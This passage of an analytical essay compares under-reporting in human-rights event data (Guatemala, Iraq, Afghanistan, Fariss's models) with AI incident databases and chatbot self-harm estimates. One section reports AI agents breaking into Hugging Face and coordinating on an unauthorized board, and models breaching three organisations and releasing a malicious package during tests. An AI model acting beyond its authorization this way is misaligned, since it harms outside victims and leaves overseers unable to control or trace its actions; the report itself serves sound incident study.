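| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harms represented by AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10-fold |
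| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, but there were so few that one more or one fewer in 2024 would change the result considerably. The researchers' separate estimate of all conversations in which a chatbot responded harmfully rose only 1.7-fold.

Specification violations can be counted by reply or by conversation, and the two counts can rank models differently. Suppose two models each have 100 conversations of 50 replies. The first breaks a rule 20 times, all in one long conversation with a distressed user. The second breaks it ten times, in ten different conversations. The first model has the higher violation rate per reply (0.4% against 0.2%), but the second has the higher rate per conversation (10% against 1%). An analyst who wants to know how many users encounter a violation should count conversations, while one who wants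 to know how often the model makes the wrong choice should count replies. In either case, exposure has to be measured in the same unit as the violations.

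## How many events do the records miss when a second source exists?

After choosing a unit to count, an analyst can estimate how much a record misses by checking it against another record of the same events. If a prison infirmary's log lists 200 injuries from beatings and newspapers reported ten of them, the newspapers' recording probability for these injuries is 5%. That probability may be lower for beatings that left no injury. The comparison also leaves out beatings that appear in neither source, and researchers have to estimate the number of those by other methods.

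A second record of state violence rarely becomes available while the violence continues. Researchers have mostly had to wait until someone leaked an army's files or survivors felt safe enough to talk.

### Guatemala's newspapers in 1982

Guatemala's government fought left-wing guerrillas from 1960 to 1996, and its forces killed civilians throughout. In *State Violence in Guatemala, 1960-1996*, Ball, Kobrak and Spirer (1999) analysed a database of these killings built by the CIIDH, a Guatemalan human-rights centre. The centre's staff searched the newspapers in the national archives for every date of the conflict and found more than 10,000 cases. They took another 4,000 from the files and publications of human-rights and church groups. They also gathered more than 5,000 testimonies, most of them through their own interviews, two-thirds of which were in Maya languages. Each case is what one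 source reported about one time and place, so the analysts had to find the killings that appeared in several cases and count each one only once.

The newspapers reported 31 killings in rural areas for 1982. The whole database has more than 18,000 rural victims for that year, so the press reported fewer than one in 500. Some of the 18,000 may be duplicates, because the analysts could not check unnamed victims. But even if half were duplicates, the newspapers would have reported only about one rural killing in 290.

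Newspapers had earlier been a better source. They provide most of the database's information on the years before 1977, and their reports roughly followed the pattern of killing in the city and the countryside. Rural reports then fell to almost nothing from 1979, as the army moved its campaign into the western highlands, where many Maya communities live. Anyone who relied on newspapers would have concluded that the violence was easing when it was at its worst. The papers reported fewer killings under General Lucas García (1978–1982) than under his less repressive predecessor, and fewer still under General Ríos Montt, whose 17 months in power account for 43% of all the dated state killings in the database.

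Ball and colleagues give several reasons. Journalists were afraid. The database lists seven murders of journalists in July and August 1980, and the press stopped reporting the violence in September. Businesses withdrew their advertising from papers that printed denunciations of state terror, and Ríos Montt later banned news that might cause confusion or panic. Reporters based in the capital also had few contacts in Maya communities, which were hard to reach and even harder to enter. The newspapers' middle-class readers preferred news about the economy, sport and social events, so even a free press might have given the massacres little space.

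Nobody can say how much each reason contributed, but censorship alone does not explain why coverage was worse in the highlands. It applied to the whole country, yet newspapers still printed some reports of killings in the capital. Distance and readers' indifference probably reduced coverage of the highlands further, although the army may also have been more anxious to hide what it was doing there.

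Newspapers did not report the massacres either, despite their scale. Almost half of the deaths in the database were in groups of more than 50, mostly in villages that soldiers destroyed. The database names almost 80% of the people who were killed alone, but only about 1% of those killed in groups of ten or more. A survivor might name one or two relatives and estimate how many neighbours had died with them.

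The interviews also have gaps. The CIIDH started by interviewing people in northern Quiché who had hidden from the army for years, and only later sent teams to other regions. Villages that the teams did not reach, or where nobody survived, may have left no testimony. 1982 may therefore stand out partly because of where the interviewers went. But other groups were documenting the same violence at the time, and Americas Watch described 69 massacres in Ríos Montt's first hundred days, so the peak is probably real, even if its exact height is uncertain.

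Newspapers are again the database's main source for the years after civilian government returned in 1986, so an analyst who dropped them because of their failure in 1982 would lose much of what the database has on other periods. In *Views to a Kill*, Davenport and Ball (2002) compared newspapers, human-rights documents and eyewitness interviews in Guatemala and found that each concentrated on different types and aspects of repression, depending partly on the observers' aims and partly on the events themselves. Combining all three still doesn't give a full list, because many killings never reached any documentation project, as Ball (2000) notes in an analysis for the country's truth commission.

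Guatemala was also the well-covered country in Hafner-Burton and Ron's comparison with Ethiopia. They compared coverage in foreign magazines, which Guatemalan censors could not control. A country can therefore get plenty of attention abroad in the years when its own press is silent.

### Iraq Body Count and the army's logs

The Iraq Body Count project lists civilian deaths in Iraq, mainly from press reports. In October 2010, WikiLeaks published the US military's internal logs, which record 109,032 violent deaths between January 2004 and December 2009. The military classed 66,081 of the dead as civilians. Two teams have since checked how many of the deaths in the logs were already on Iraq Body Count's list and got very different answers.

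Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a systematic random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs. They looked for each one on the press-based list and rated the likelihood of a match from 0 (none) to 3 (almost certain). Iraq Body Count had published its own preliminary check soon after the leak. Its staff examined all 239 civilian entries with 20 or more deaths, plus a random sample of 300 smaller ones (*Iraq War Logs*, 2010).

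| | Carpenter and colleagues | Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the logs already on the list | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| Smallest incidents | 17.4% of incidents with one death | About 73% of deaths in incidents with one or two |
| Large incidents | 94.1% of incidents with 20 or more deaths | Over 95% of deaths in incidents with ten or more |

The teams agree that the press-based list contained nearly all the large incidents, but they disagree about the small ones. Small incidents were so common that this disagreement changes the result for the whole war. According to Carpenter and colleagues' figures, the list lacked more than half of the deaths that the military had recorded, compared with less than a fifth according to Iraq Body Count's.

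The teams probably used different standards for a match. A log entry for an unidentified man shot in Baghdad might fit several press reports from the same week. A strict reader would reject all of them, and a lenient one would accept the closest. Both would have little doubt about how to match a bomb that killed 40 people in a market. Neither team was neutral. Iraq Body Count was assessing its own work, and Les Roberts had earlier co-written a survey in *The Lancet* that put violent deaths at about 601,000, a figure that is easier to defend if press-based lists miss many deaths. The effect of event size is more certain because both teams found it.

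The result also depends on whether one counts incidents or deaths. Carpenter and colleagues found likely matches for 488 of 2,409 incidents. That is 20%, although their abstract gives 23.8%, perhaps because they left some records out of the calculation. Either way, the list included a much smaller share of the incidents than of the deaths, because the incidents it missed were mostly small.

The military's logs were incomplete too. Iraq Body Count estimates that about 64,000 civilian deaths appeared in both sources, 15,000 only in the logs and 27,000 only on its own list. The logs lacked roughly 30% of the deaths the project found for the same period. Iraq Body Count has evidence of at least 1,226 civilian deaths in the two US assaults on Fallujah in 2004, but the logs record almost 800 "Enemy" deaths there and hardly any civilian ones. Across the whole war, press reports and other public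 sources dispute the label for about 14% of the people soldiers recorded as "Enemy". Clerical errors caused further omissions, since some entries describe deaths in the text but have a zero in the column for the number killed.

Soldiers kept these logs for internal use, so they had less reason to hide deaths than they would in a press release. But they still decided whether the people they had killed were civilians. An AI developer that grades its own model's replies is in a similar position, because it has the fullest records and an interest in how they are classified.

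In comments in the BBC's *Wikileaks*, Roberts said that the press-based list and the logs probably had "the same lens", with many reports coming from the Iraqi government, too much coverage of Baghdad and large events, and too little of single killings. If so, reporters often missed the same killings that the military missed, and even a careful match would make the list look more complete than it was. Patrick Ball told the Columbia Journalism Review that Iraq Body Count was "very good at covering the bombs that go off in markets". According to the same article, quiet assassinations and skirmishes away from the capital often got little or no coverage.

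Carpenter and colleagues also found that events in less violent areas seemed far more likely to be on the list. In Guatemala, too, the press recorded the smallest share of killings where killings were most numerous. When the share of events recorded falls as violence rises, a press-based count understates the difference between quiet places and violent ones.

Size had almost opposite effects on reporting in Iraq and Guatemala, because a large event is more likely to enter the record only if somebody can get the news out. A bomb in a Baghdad market was certain to have witnesses, and reporters in the city could talk to them. When Guatemalan soldiers destroyed a highland village, the survivors were isolated and afraid, and the newspapers could not print what they knew.

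### Similar totals, different events

The military records on Afghanistan published by WikiLeaks allowed researchers to run a more detailed test of ACLED, a database of political violence and protest that relies largely on news reports. In 2010, O'Loughlin and colleagues compared the two sources and found that they agreed well. Both showed escalations in the same months and the most violence in the same provinces.

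Weidmann (2013) pointed out in *The higher the better?* that these comparisons were very coarse because they added up events over the whole country or over two years. He kept only the deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, which left 2,568 events from ACLED and 3,559 from the military. He then divided Afghanistan into units of place and time and noted whether each source had at least one event in each.

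| Unit | Number of units | Violent according to ACLED | Violent according to the military | Correlation | Units violent in the military records that were also violent in ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 816 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 0.68 | 85% |
| District and week | 41,392 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 0.29 | About 27% |
| 20 km square and three days | 546,507 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.15 | About 13% |

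The first five columns come from Weidmann. The 85% is based on his counts (429 of 503 province-months), and the other two percentages follow from his correlations and the shares of violent units.

The sources mostly agree at the level of provinces and months. At the level of districts and weeks, however, ACLED has an event in only about a quarter of the district-weeks where the military data has one. The military's larger number of events doesn't explain this, because most of the violent district-weeks in ACLED are also missing from the military data. Two AI incident databases could likewise show the same rise from one year to the next and still have few incidents in common.

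Some of these mismatches are events that both sources recorded but put in different places. Soldiers noted positions with GPS receivers, while ACLED's coders had only the location in a news report, often the nearest town. Weidmann argues that this can explain some of the disagreement over 20 km squares but not over districts, because news reports usually name the district. Wrong dates could also create mismatches. If a newspaper dated a Saturday clash to the following week, the clash would count as a miss for both sources. ACLED's true coverage is therefore probably somewhat higher than the figures in the last column.

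Weidmann also matched the military records with news-based events from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, in work he describes on the political-science site Good Authority. When few people had witnessed an event, news reports tended to be less accurate about where it took place and how many people died. ACLED acknowledges that media coverage of Afghanistan has long suffered from poor access to the remotest regions and to areas under insurgent control.

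### Mobile phones and the news

Under-reporting does more harm to research when it depends on the factor being studied. Political scientists have asked whether mobile phones lead to more violence, for example by helping insurgents coordinate, but phones also help witnesses call reporters. Suppose insurgents carry out 100 attacks in areas with phone coverage and 100 in areas without it, and the press reports 40 of the attacks in areas with coverage and 20 of those in areas without. A study using press data would find twice as much violence in the areas with coverage, even though phones had no effect on the number of attacks.

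Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, checked which attacks in a military dataset had appeared in the international news. By his account, the dataset contains almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. He found that mobile phone coverage robustly predicted whether an attack was reported. Using only the press-reported attacks, he found that phone coverage appeared to increase violence. With the full military data, he writes in a summary of the article, "we would conclude that there is no effect". The article's abstract makes a weaker claim, attributing the apparent effect only partly to reporting.

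Most researchers have no military dataset, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only press data. It assumes that an attack that kills 20 people will be reported with or without phone coverage, while one that kills a single person may go unreported without it. If phones cause violence, their estimated effect should be about the same for deadly and minor attacks, but if they mainly increase reporting, the effect should shrink as attacks become deadlier.

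Weidmann applied the test to a study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, who had linked phone coverage to violence in Africa, and the effect did shrink. The test sorts events by the number of deaths and estimates the effect in successive groups, but many events have the same estimated toll, so the analyst has to choose how to order them. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied with their own versions of the test. When they broke ties using the highest estimate of deaths, they found the results "not suggestive of reporting bias". The African case remains in dispute. The Afghan finding is better supported, because Weidmann could see directly which attacks had gone unreported.

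Guatemala also shows where the test could fail. The test relies on severe events being recorded almost everywhere, but in 1982 the Guatemalan press missed the worst massacres of the war.

The spread of coding agents may distort counts of posted screenshots the way phones distort counts of attacks, because agents also produce the logs that users post.

### Asking people who mistyped a web address

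In *Anonymous Online Survey Detection (and Journalist Verification) of Political Violence, Social Unrest*, Shaver, Loomis and colleagues (2025) created a second source by surveying people in Bangladesh and Pakistan around each country's 2024 election, and again in Bangladesh after the uprising that removed its prime minister. Internet users who mistyped an address or followed a link to a dormant website saw an invitation to take part. Those who accepted could anonymously report any incidents from the previous two weeks that they had seen or knew about in their district. In all, 36,516 people answered at least some of the questions and reported 15,227 incidents.

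Anonymous respondents may invent incidents. In an earlier survey of the same type, during protests in Iran in 2017 and 2018, about 49% of the observations were protests reported in places and on days for which news-based data had none, but nobody had checked the answers. For Bangladesh and Pakistan, the researchers therefore hired local journalists who had worked for major news agencies. The journalists investigated whether a large random sample of the reported incidents had happened.

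The researchers then looked for the confirmed incidents in ACLED. They included only event types that ACLED covers and matched generously, accepting any event of the right type in the same sub-district within several days. ACLED still lacked the overwhelming majority of the confirmed incidents.

The survey recorded many more events of some types than ACLED did, but ACLED recorded more of others, so the researchers recommend using the two together. They accepted only about 50 survey responses a day from each country, to keep the journalists' workload manageable, so their list was not meant to be complete. The journalists' checks may also have let through a few rumours that several local people believed.

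Other features of the design probably make ACLED look better than it would on a fuller test. The journalists received only reports of incidents that the community was likely to know about, such as protests, arson and attacks on the police. The researchers held back reports of sexual violence, partly to protect the victims and partly because a journalist probably couldn't have confirmed them. If press-based data lack most of the public incidents, they presumably lack an even larger share of the private ones. The survey can't show how much larger. It also reached only people with internet access, in two countries where relatively few have it.

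### AI incidents that developers found late

Nobody appears to have published a comparable check of an AI incident database against a developer's logs. The closest substitute is the earlier estimate from OpenAI's figures, which implied that AIID's entries matched about three in a million of the harmful chatbot replies about self-harm. In 2026, though, a few cases came to light in which AI agents had acted without authorization and the developer learned of it, or told the public, only afterwards.

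On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had ended three days earlier. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and found the next day, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August.

The breach left extensive written evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

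Anthropic's disclosure took longer. On 30 July, it announced that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest case about three months late. Mythos 5 had also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

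Public databases probably did not record either case first. AIID and AIM work mainly from published reports, so they are unlikely to have listed the attack on Hugging Face before 16 July, or identified OpenAI's agents as the cause before 20 July. They are also unlikely to have listed Anthropic's cases before 30 July, unless one of the three organisations had already spoken publicly about its break-in. GovAI's list of the sources that made the recent incidents public does not include any incident databases either.

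Screenshots would not have helped much either, because all these incidents took place during evaluations, where there was no ordinary user to notice something odd and post it on X. Victims can't always tell whose agent was responsible, and GovAI recommends that reporting rules require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, because the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and their limited scope left important questions open.

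These cases all became public, so we can't tell from them what share of such incidents developers discover. But the delays show that a developer can hold the relevant logs and still learn of an incident days after the victim does.

### Which events go missing

In the human-rights comparisons, records were more likely to miss an event if it killed few people, took place far from the capital or outside mobile coverage, or happened where violence was already intense. Most of these features reduce the number of people who know about an event and can safely tell a reporter. Intense violence does this by killing or frightening witnesses, and it also leaves reporters with more events than they can cover.

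The list for AI is more speculative because it rests on a handful of cases. Damage to an outside company seems to matter most, because it creates a witness whom the developer doesn't control. If OpenAI's agents had planned the same attack and failed to get in, Hugging Face might have had nothing to report. In an ordinary conversation, the user witnesses a violation but may not recognise it. There may be no outside witness to a violation during training or testing, in which case only the developer's staff can look for it.

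The effect of size is harder to apply to AI incidents. A massacre is one large event, and outside a war zone like the Guatemalan highlands it would be hard to miss. A faulty model update can affect as many people or far more, but each user sees only her own conversation. Even if the total harm is large, the update's chance of entering a public record is closer to that of a single killing in Baghdad than to that of a market bombing.

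## Does a rising count mean that violations are becoming more frequent?

A count can rise because violations become more common or because people record more of them. Human-rights researchers have argued for years about which is happening, mostly because they expected an improvement that did not appear. Between the late 1970s and 2010, democracy spread and monitoring got better, yet average scores on the main standards-based measures hardly changed. Either governments treated people no better than before, or monitors had begun to apply stricter standards.

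### Longer reports, harsher scores

Clark and Sikkink (2010) argue in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* that better information can make a country's conduct appear to get worse. There were very few reliable sources on human rights in 1975. Many more organisations now report, and they cover a wider range of abuses. A government whose conduct has not changed may therefore get a longer and more damaging report.

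Clark and Sikkink tested this on Latin America. They found that scores on both the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI index varied with the length of the reports behind them, even after controlling for the level of abuse. In Brazil, coders scored later years of widespread police abuse about as badly as the earlier years of large-scale killings and disappearances. Clark and Sikkink also compared the scores with deaths and disappearances that truth commissions had documented in five countries, and found that countries tended to keep the worst scores once they had received them.

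CIRI's scale helps explain why. Its early guidelines gave the worst score for 50 or more violations of a given type, so a government that killed 5,000 people one year and 60 the next would get the worst score both years. In practice, the reports often contained no numbers, and coders relied on their wording instead.

Clark and Sikkink describe the effects they found as mild to moderate, which suggests that better information could hide a modest improvement but probably not a dramatic one.

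The US State Department's reports on Guatemala show how much the source material changed, according to figures in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014).

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the section on torture | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| Words in the whole report | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| CIRI torture score | Frequent (0) | Some (1) | Frequent (0) |

Guatemala got the same score in 2001, five years after its civil war ended, as in 1981, when the army was moving its campaign into the highlands. The police may still have tortured people frequently in 2001, but the State Department also wrote eleven times as much about torture that year as in 1981, and a coder with more to read is more likely to find a pattern.

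### A statistical model with a moving threshold

Fariss argues that monitors have come to hold governments to a higher "standard of accountability". They look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse. Courts have also raised their standards. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

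To measure the change, he combined 13 variables covering 1949 to 2010. Eight are standards-based, including the terror scale and the CIRI scores. The other five are events-based and record whether a country had a genocide, a mass killing or political executions in a given year. He treats all 13 as imperfect signs of a government's respect for people's physical safety, which can't be observed directly. The model estimates this respect for each country *i* in each year *t* as θᵢₜ, and higher values mean more respect.

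For the torture score, the core of the model looks like this:

probability of a "frequent torture" score = F(αₜ − β × θᵢₜ)

F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The slope β measures how strongly the score depends on conduct. The threshold αₜ measures how strict the monitors are in year *t*. A higher threshold makes the worst score more likely for the same conduct.

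Suppose that β is 1 and a country's θ is 0. With a threshold of 0, the country has a 50% chance of a "frequent torture" score. If monitors become stricter and the threshold rises to 1, the chance rises to 73%, although the police behave as before. If the country's θ then also rises to 1, the chance falls back to 50%. Torture scores alone can't distinguish this improvement from a case where neither the police nor the monitors changed. The models of Amnesty's torture allegations had a similar problem, because the data showed only the product of violations and recording probability.

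Fariss solves this by letting the thresholds of the eight standards-based variables vary from year to year while holding those of the five events-based variables constant. If the threshold for recording a genocide or mass killing really is fixed, and governments had not changed, such events should be recorded as often as before. When they are recorded less often, the model raises θ. It accounts for the lack of a similar improvement in torture scores by raising αₜ.

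He trusts the events-based data as a reference because researchers revise them when a truth commission or a historian uncovers something new, whereas nobody revises Amnesty's report for 1981. Mass killings are also easier to identify than torture. With these data as the reference, average conduct worsens until the late 1970s and then improves, but it stays roughly flat if all thresholds are held constant.

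The model with moving thresholds also fits the data better. It scores 53,706 against 55,027 on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. Lower is better, and statisticians regard a gap of ten as substantial. This is good evidence that the relationship between the scores and the events changed over time, but weaker evidence of why, because a fall in mass killing without any fall in torture would also change it.

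The "fixed" reference also has weaknesses. Three of the five events-based datasets end in the 1980s and another begins in 1989, so only one covers years both before and after 1989. Fariss accepts that better access has probably made events-based data more accurate too. If researchers now hear of killings they would have missed in 1960, he understates the improvement. But data for the most recent years may still lack killings that a future truth commission will document, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

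### Does less mass killing mean less torture?

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) object in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the model gives heavy weight to rare mass killings such as genocide and little to common violations such as torture. Cingranelli co-created the CIRI index, so he was also defending his own data.

In *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov kept the mass-killing data but replaced the real scores for lesser violations with random numbers, and the improving trend still appeared. It also appeared when they used only the five mass-killing indicators. According to PoliSciData's *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, a summary of their article, the trend disappeared when they gave every type of violation equal influence.

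In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replies that his critics focused on how academics turn reports into scores, while his argument is about how monitors write the reports. He adds that further simulations support his conclusion.

The random-number test shows convincingly where the trend comes from, but not that the trend is wrong. If monitors did become stricter about torture, torture scores are a poor guide to change over time, and a good model should get its trend from other data. Giving all the variables equal influence is no more neutral, because it assumes that the torture scores can be trusted. The dispute therefore depends on whether mass killing and torture rise and fall together. They may not, because a government that stops massacring villagers can go on beating detainees. The evidence that governments commit fewer mass killings than in the 1970s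 is fairly strong, but the evidence that they torture fewer people is much weaker.

### Did the monitors change, or the coders?

Scores can become harsher when monitors turn events into reports or when coders turn reports into scores. Political scientists call drift at the first stage "events-to-reports" bias and drift at the second "reports-to-scores" bias.

The Political Terror Scale's research group tested its coders in 2016. It removed the dates from about 200 State Department reports on conditions in 2005, mixed them with reports on 2015, and gave them all to the coders without explaining the purpose. The group then compared the new scores for 2005 with the scores an earlier team gave the same reports in 2006. More than two-thirds matched. Of the rest, 38 were milder than the originals and 21 were harsher, so the newer coders were, if anything, slightly more lenient, but the average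 difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A second test used 29 machine-learning models, each trained to predict scores from the wording of reports in one ten-year period, to score the reports for 2012 to 2016. Models trained on early reports did worse than those trained on later ones, and their scores were too lenient. The change was mostly in torture and political imprisonment, with little change in killings and disappearances. Fariss had found a change for killings and none for imprisonment, so researchers still don't agree on which standards changed.

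The machine-learning test can't show which stage changed, because it only measures how words correspond to scores. The experiment largely rules out the coders as the cause, but only for the decade from 2005, and most of the disputed period came earlier. Together, the tests make stricter or better-informed monitors the most likely cause. They don't show how much governments' actual conduct improved.

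Incident databases could change in similar ways if editors start accepting milder cases or find more of the cases that always met their definition. The obvious equivalent of Fariss's solution would be to use AI-related deaths as the fixed reference, assuming the press reports nearly all of them. The objection to his model would also apply here, because a developer can improve a chatbot's replies about suicide without making it less prone to flattery.

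Specifications have an advantage over Amnesty's standards because their changes are written down and dated. If a new version adds a rule, the same replies will contain more violations than before, but an analyst with the transcripts can judge the replies from both years against the same version.

### 233 incidents, then 362

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Monthly incidents in the OECD's monitor reached 435 at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 over recent months, about ten times AIID's monthly average for 2025.

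These totals are provisional. The earlier analysis of AIID's deepfake incidents counted 346 for 2025, which is 16 fewer. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that AIID keeps updating its numbers, including those for past years, so late additions probably account for the gap. Recent years have had less time to accumulate these additions. Comparing this year's first count with an up-to-date count for last year therefore understates growth, while relying on an early count for last year that was never updated overstates it.

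The change in the violation rate is the rise in the count divided by the growth in exposure and by the change in recording probability. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the recording probability stayed the same, the rate fell to 1.55 / 3, or about 0.52 of its 2024 level. If the recording probability also halved, the rate barely changed. The table gives the 2025 rate as a multiple of the 2024 rate for nine invented combinations of exposure growth and change in recording probability, treating each entry as one violation.

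| Growth in use | Recording probability halved | Recording probability unchanged | Recording probability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| Twofold | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Threefold | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The counts of 233 and 362 incidents are compatible with a rate that tripled and with one that fell by three-quarters. I know of no evidence that would rule out all but one column, and the probability that an incident is recorded could easily have risen or fallen. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent AIID 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, most of them after coming across an article. Some also use keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate to find cases, including ones in other languages. The total would rise if a few of them adopted better search tools and fall if a few lost interest.

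The OECD's monitor can log a long-running story more than once, so its monthly total can also rise if AI scandals stay in the news longer.

"Use" is also a vague denominator for a database that covers self-driving cars, chatbots and fake videos. More than half of AIID's 2025 incidents involved deepfake impersonation, and the number of people using ChatGPT is a poor guide to how often scammers cloned a voice. An analyst has to choose one kind of harm and estimate the relevant exposure.

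### The self-harm estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing changes in harm with changes in exposure. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. She then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure rises, she labels the trend "mitigating" when harm per exposure falls and "escalating" when it rises. If exposure falls, she labels the trend "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls. If the evidence is too poor to show a direction, she abstains.

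Their main example is their estimate, introduced earlier, of how often chatbots mishandle conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm.

The estimate of exposure starts with the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States, scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This is multiplied by a figure OpenAI published in October 2025, that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's grades of its own models' replies. These grades suggest that about 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after an update.

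| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | about 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Undesired share | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

The weekly conversation figures follow from the researchers' inputs. Added up over each year, those inputs give the totals already mentioned: harm grew 1.7-fold to 4 million conversations while exposure tripled to 12 million. Dividing one increase by the other puts the rate at about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

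Annual totals can hide large changes within a year. By these inputs, chatbots gave harmful replies in about as many conversations a week in December 2025 as in January 2024, even though seven times as many people were using them. The weekly number peaked at roughly 150,000 in July 2025, if the user base grew steadily that year, and then dropped sharply when OpenAI replaced its default model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike followed by a reversal appears as a steady change under their method. Someone who saw only the annual figures would think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025, although it had probably shrunk a great deal by then.

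### What the estimate assumes

The researchers had to make several assumptions to get this far:

- OpenAI's 0.15% applies to US users and to every chatbot, and it was the same in early 2024 as in October 2025.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- Ordinary conversations about suicide go as badly as the "challenging" ones on which OpenAI graded its models.
- GPT-4o's grades also describe the models that came before it, and most users kept the default model.
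- Other companies' chatbots improved when OpenAI's did, and by as much.

The first two matter less than they seem to, because an error in the number of conversations changes harm and exposure by the same proportion and so doesn't affect the rate. If only half as many users sought this kind of help in 2024, exposure that year would fall from 4 million conversations to 2 million and harm from 2.4 million to 1.2 million, but the rate would still be 60%. The error would still change how fast total harm appears to have grown.

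The fall in the rate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades. The user numbers only determine how much weight each month gets, and the incident databases contribute nothing to the fall.

Relying on the grades is risky because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new models are better than its old ones. The grades also cover a shrinking part of the market, as ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the overall rate would still have fallen, but to about 42% rather than 33%.

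An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use character chatbots designed to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest such service, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's grades don't show how Character.AI's chatbots behaved.

### Where the 58.6% comes from

Mengesha and colleagues gave each of the four estimates a range to express their uncertainty. They assumed a 95% probability that the true harm in each year was between half and double their estimate, and that the true exposure was within a factor of 1.5 of theirs. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

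By the paper's formulas, exposure rose and the rate fell in about 82% of draws. The reported figure is 58.6% because the researchers then move some of the weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the draws disagree about a trend's direction. This is a cautious choice, but a reader who takes 58.6% as the probability that the rate fell will underestimate how strongly the inputs support a fall.

The ranges are rough judgements. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so it exaggerates the effect of errors in the user numbers. But if the grades are biased, the rate may be more uncertain than the simulation suggests. The case for a falling rate is good if OpenAI's grades can be trusted and weak otherwise.

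### Cars and scams

The same method works better for self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and they received 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Reports almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method assigns "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The mileage is estimated from an industry association's figures and milestones that Waymo announced, and one crash can generate more than one report. But the legal duty to report makes it much less likely that the probability of a crash being recorded changed a lot between the two years.

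Mengesha and colleagues declined to judge whether deepfake investment scams had become more frequent. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but the 2025 entries represented anywhere from 23 to 970,166 harms because some described whole patterns of fraud. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI in cybercrime, so there is no 2024 figure to compare with its 4,400 complaints mentioning AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body.

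Exposure is even harder to estimate, because scammers don't disclose how many people they try to deceive and nobody records most failed attempts. The researchers think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than losses, but they don't consider the data good enough to say so formally. Most of AIID's 2025 count therefore consists of incidents whose rate is among the hardest to estimate.

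### Incidents per unit of use

Insurers want an incident rate for all of frontier AI because they have to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combine several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of usage, and plot the ratio of the two. They check how much the result changes when they leave out one or two series, and they discuss biases in both indices.

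Leaving out a series shows whether the trend depends on one unusual source, but not whether all the sources share a bias. If journalists everywhere became more interested in AI, every press-based series would rise, and so would the ratio, even if AI systems behaved as before. In the earlier notation, incidents divided by usage gives r × q, so the index follows the violation rate only while the recording probability stays constant. The observatory's 4.9-fold rise in posts on X, over a period when coding agents were spreading, shows how quickly that probability might change.

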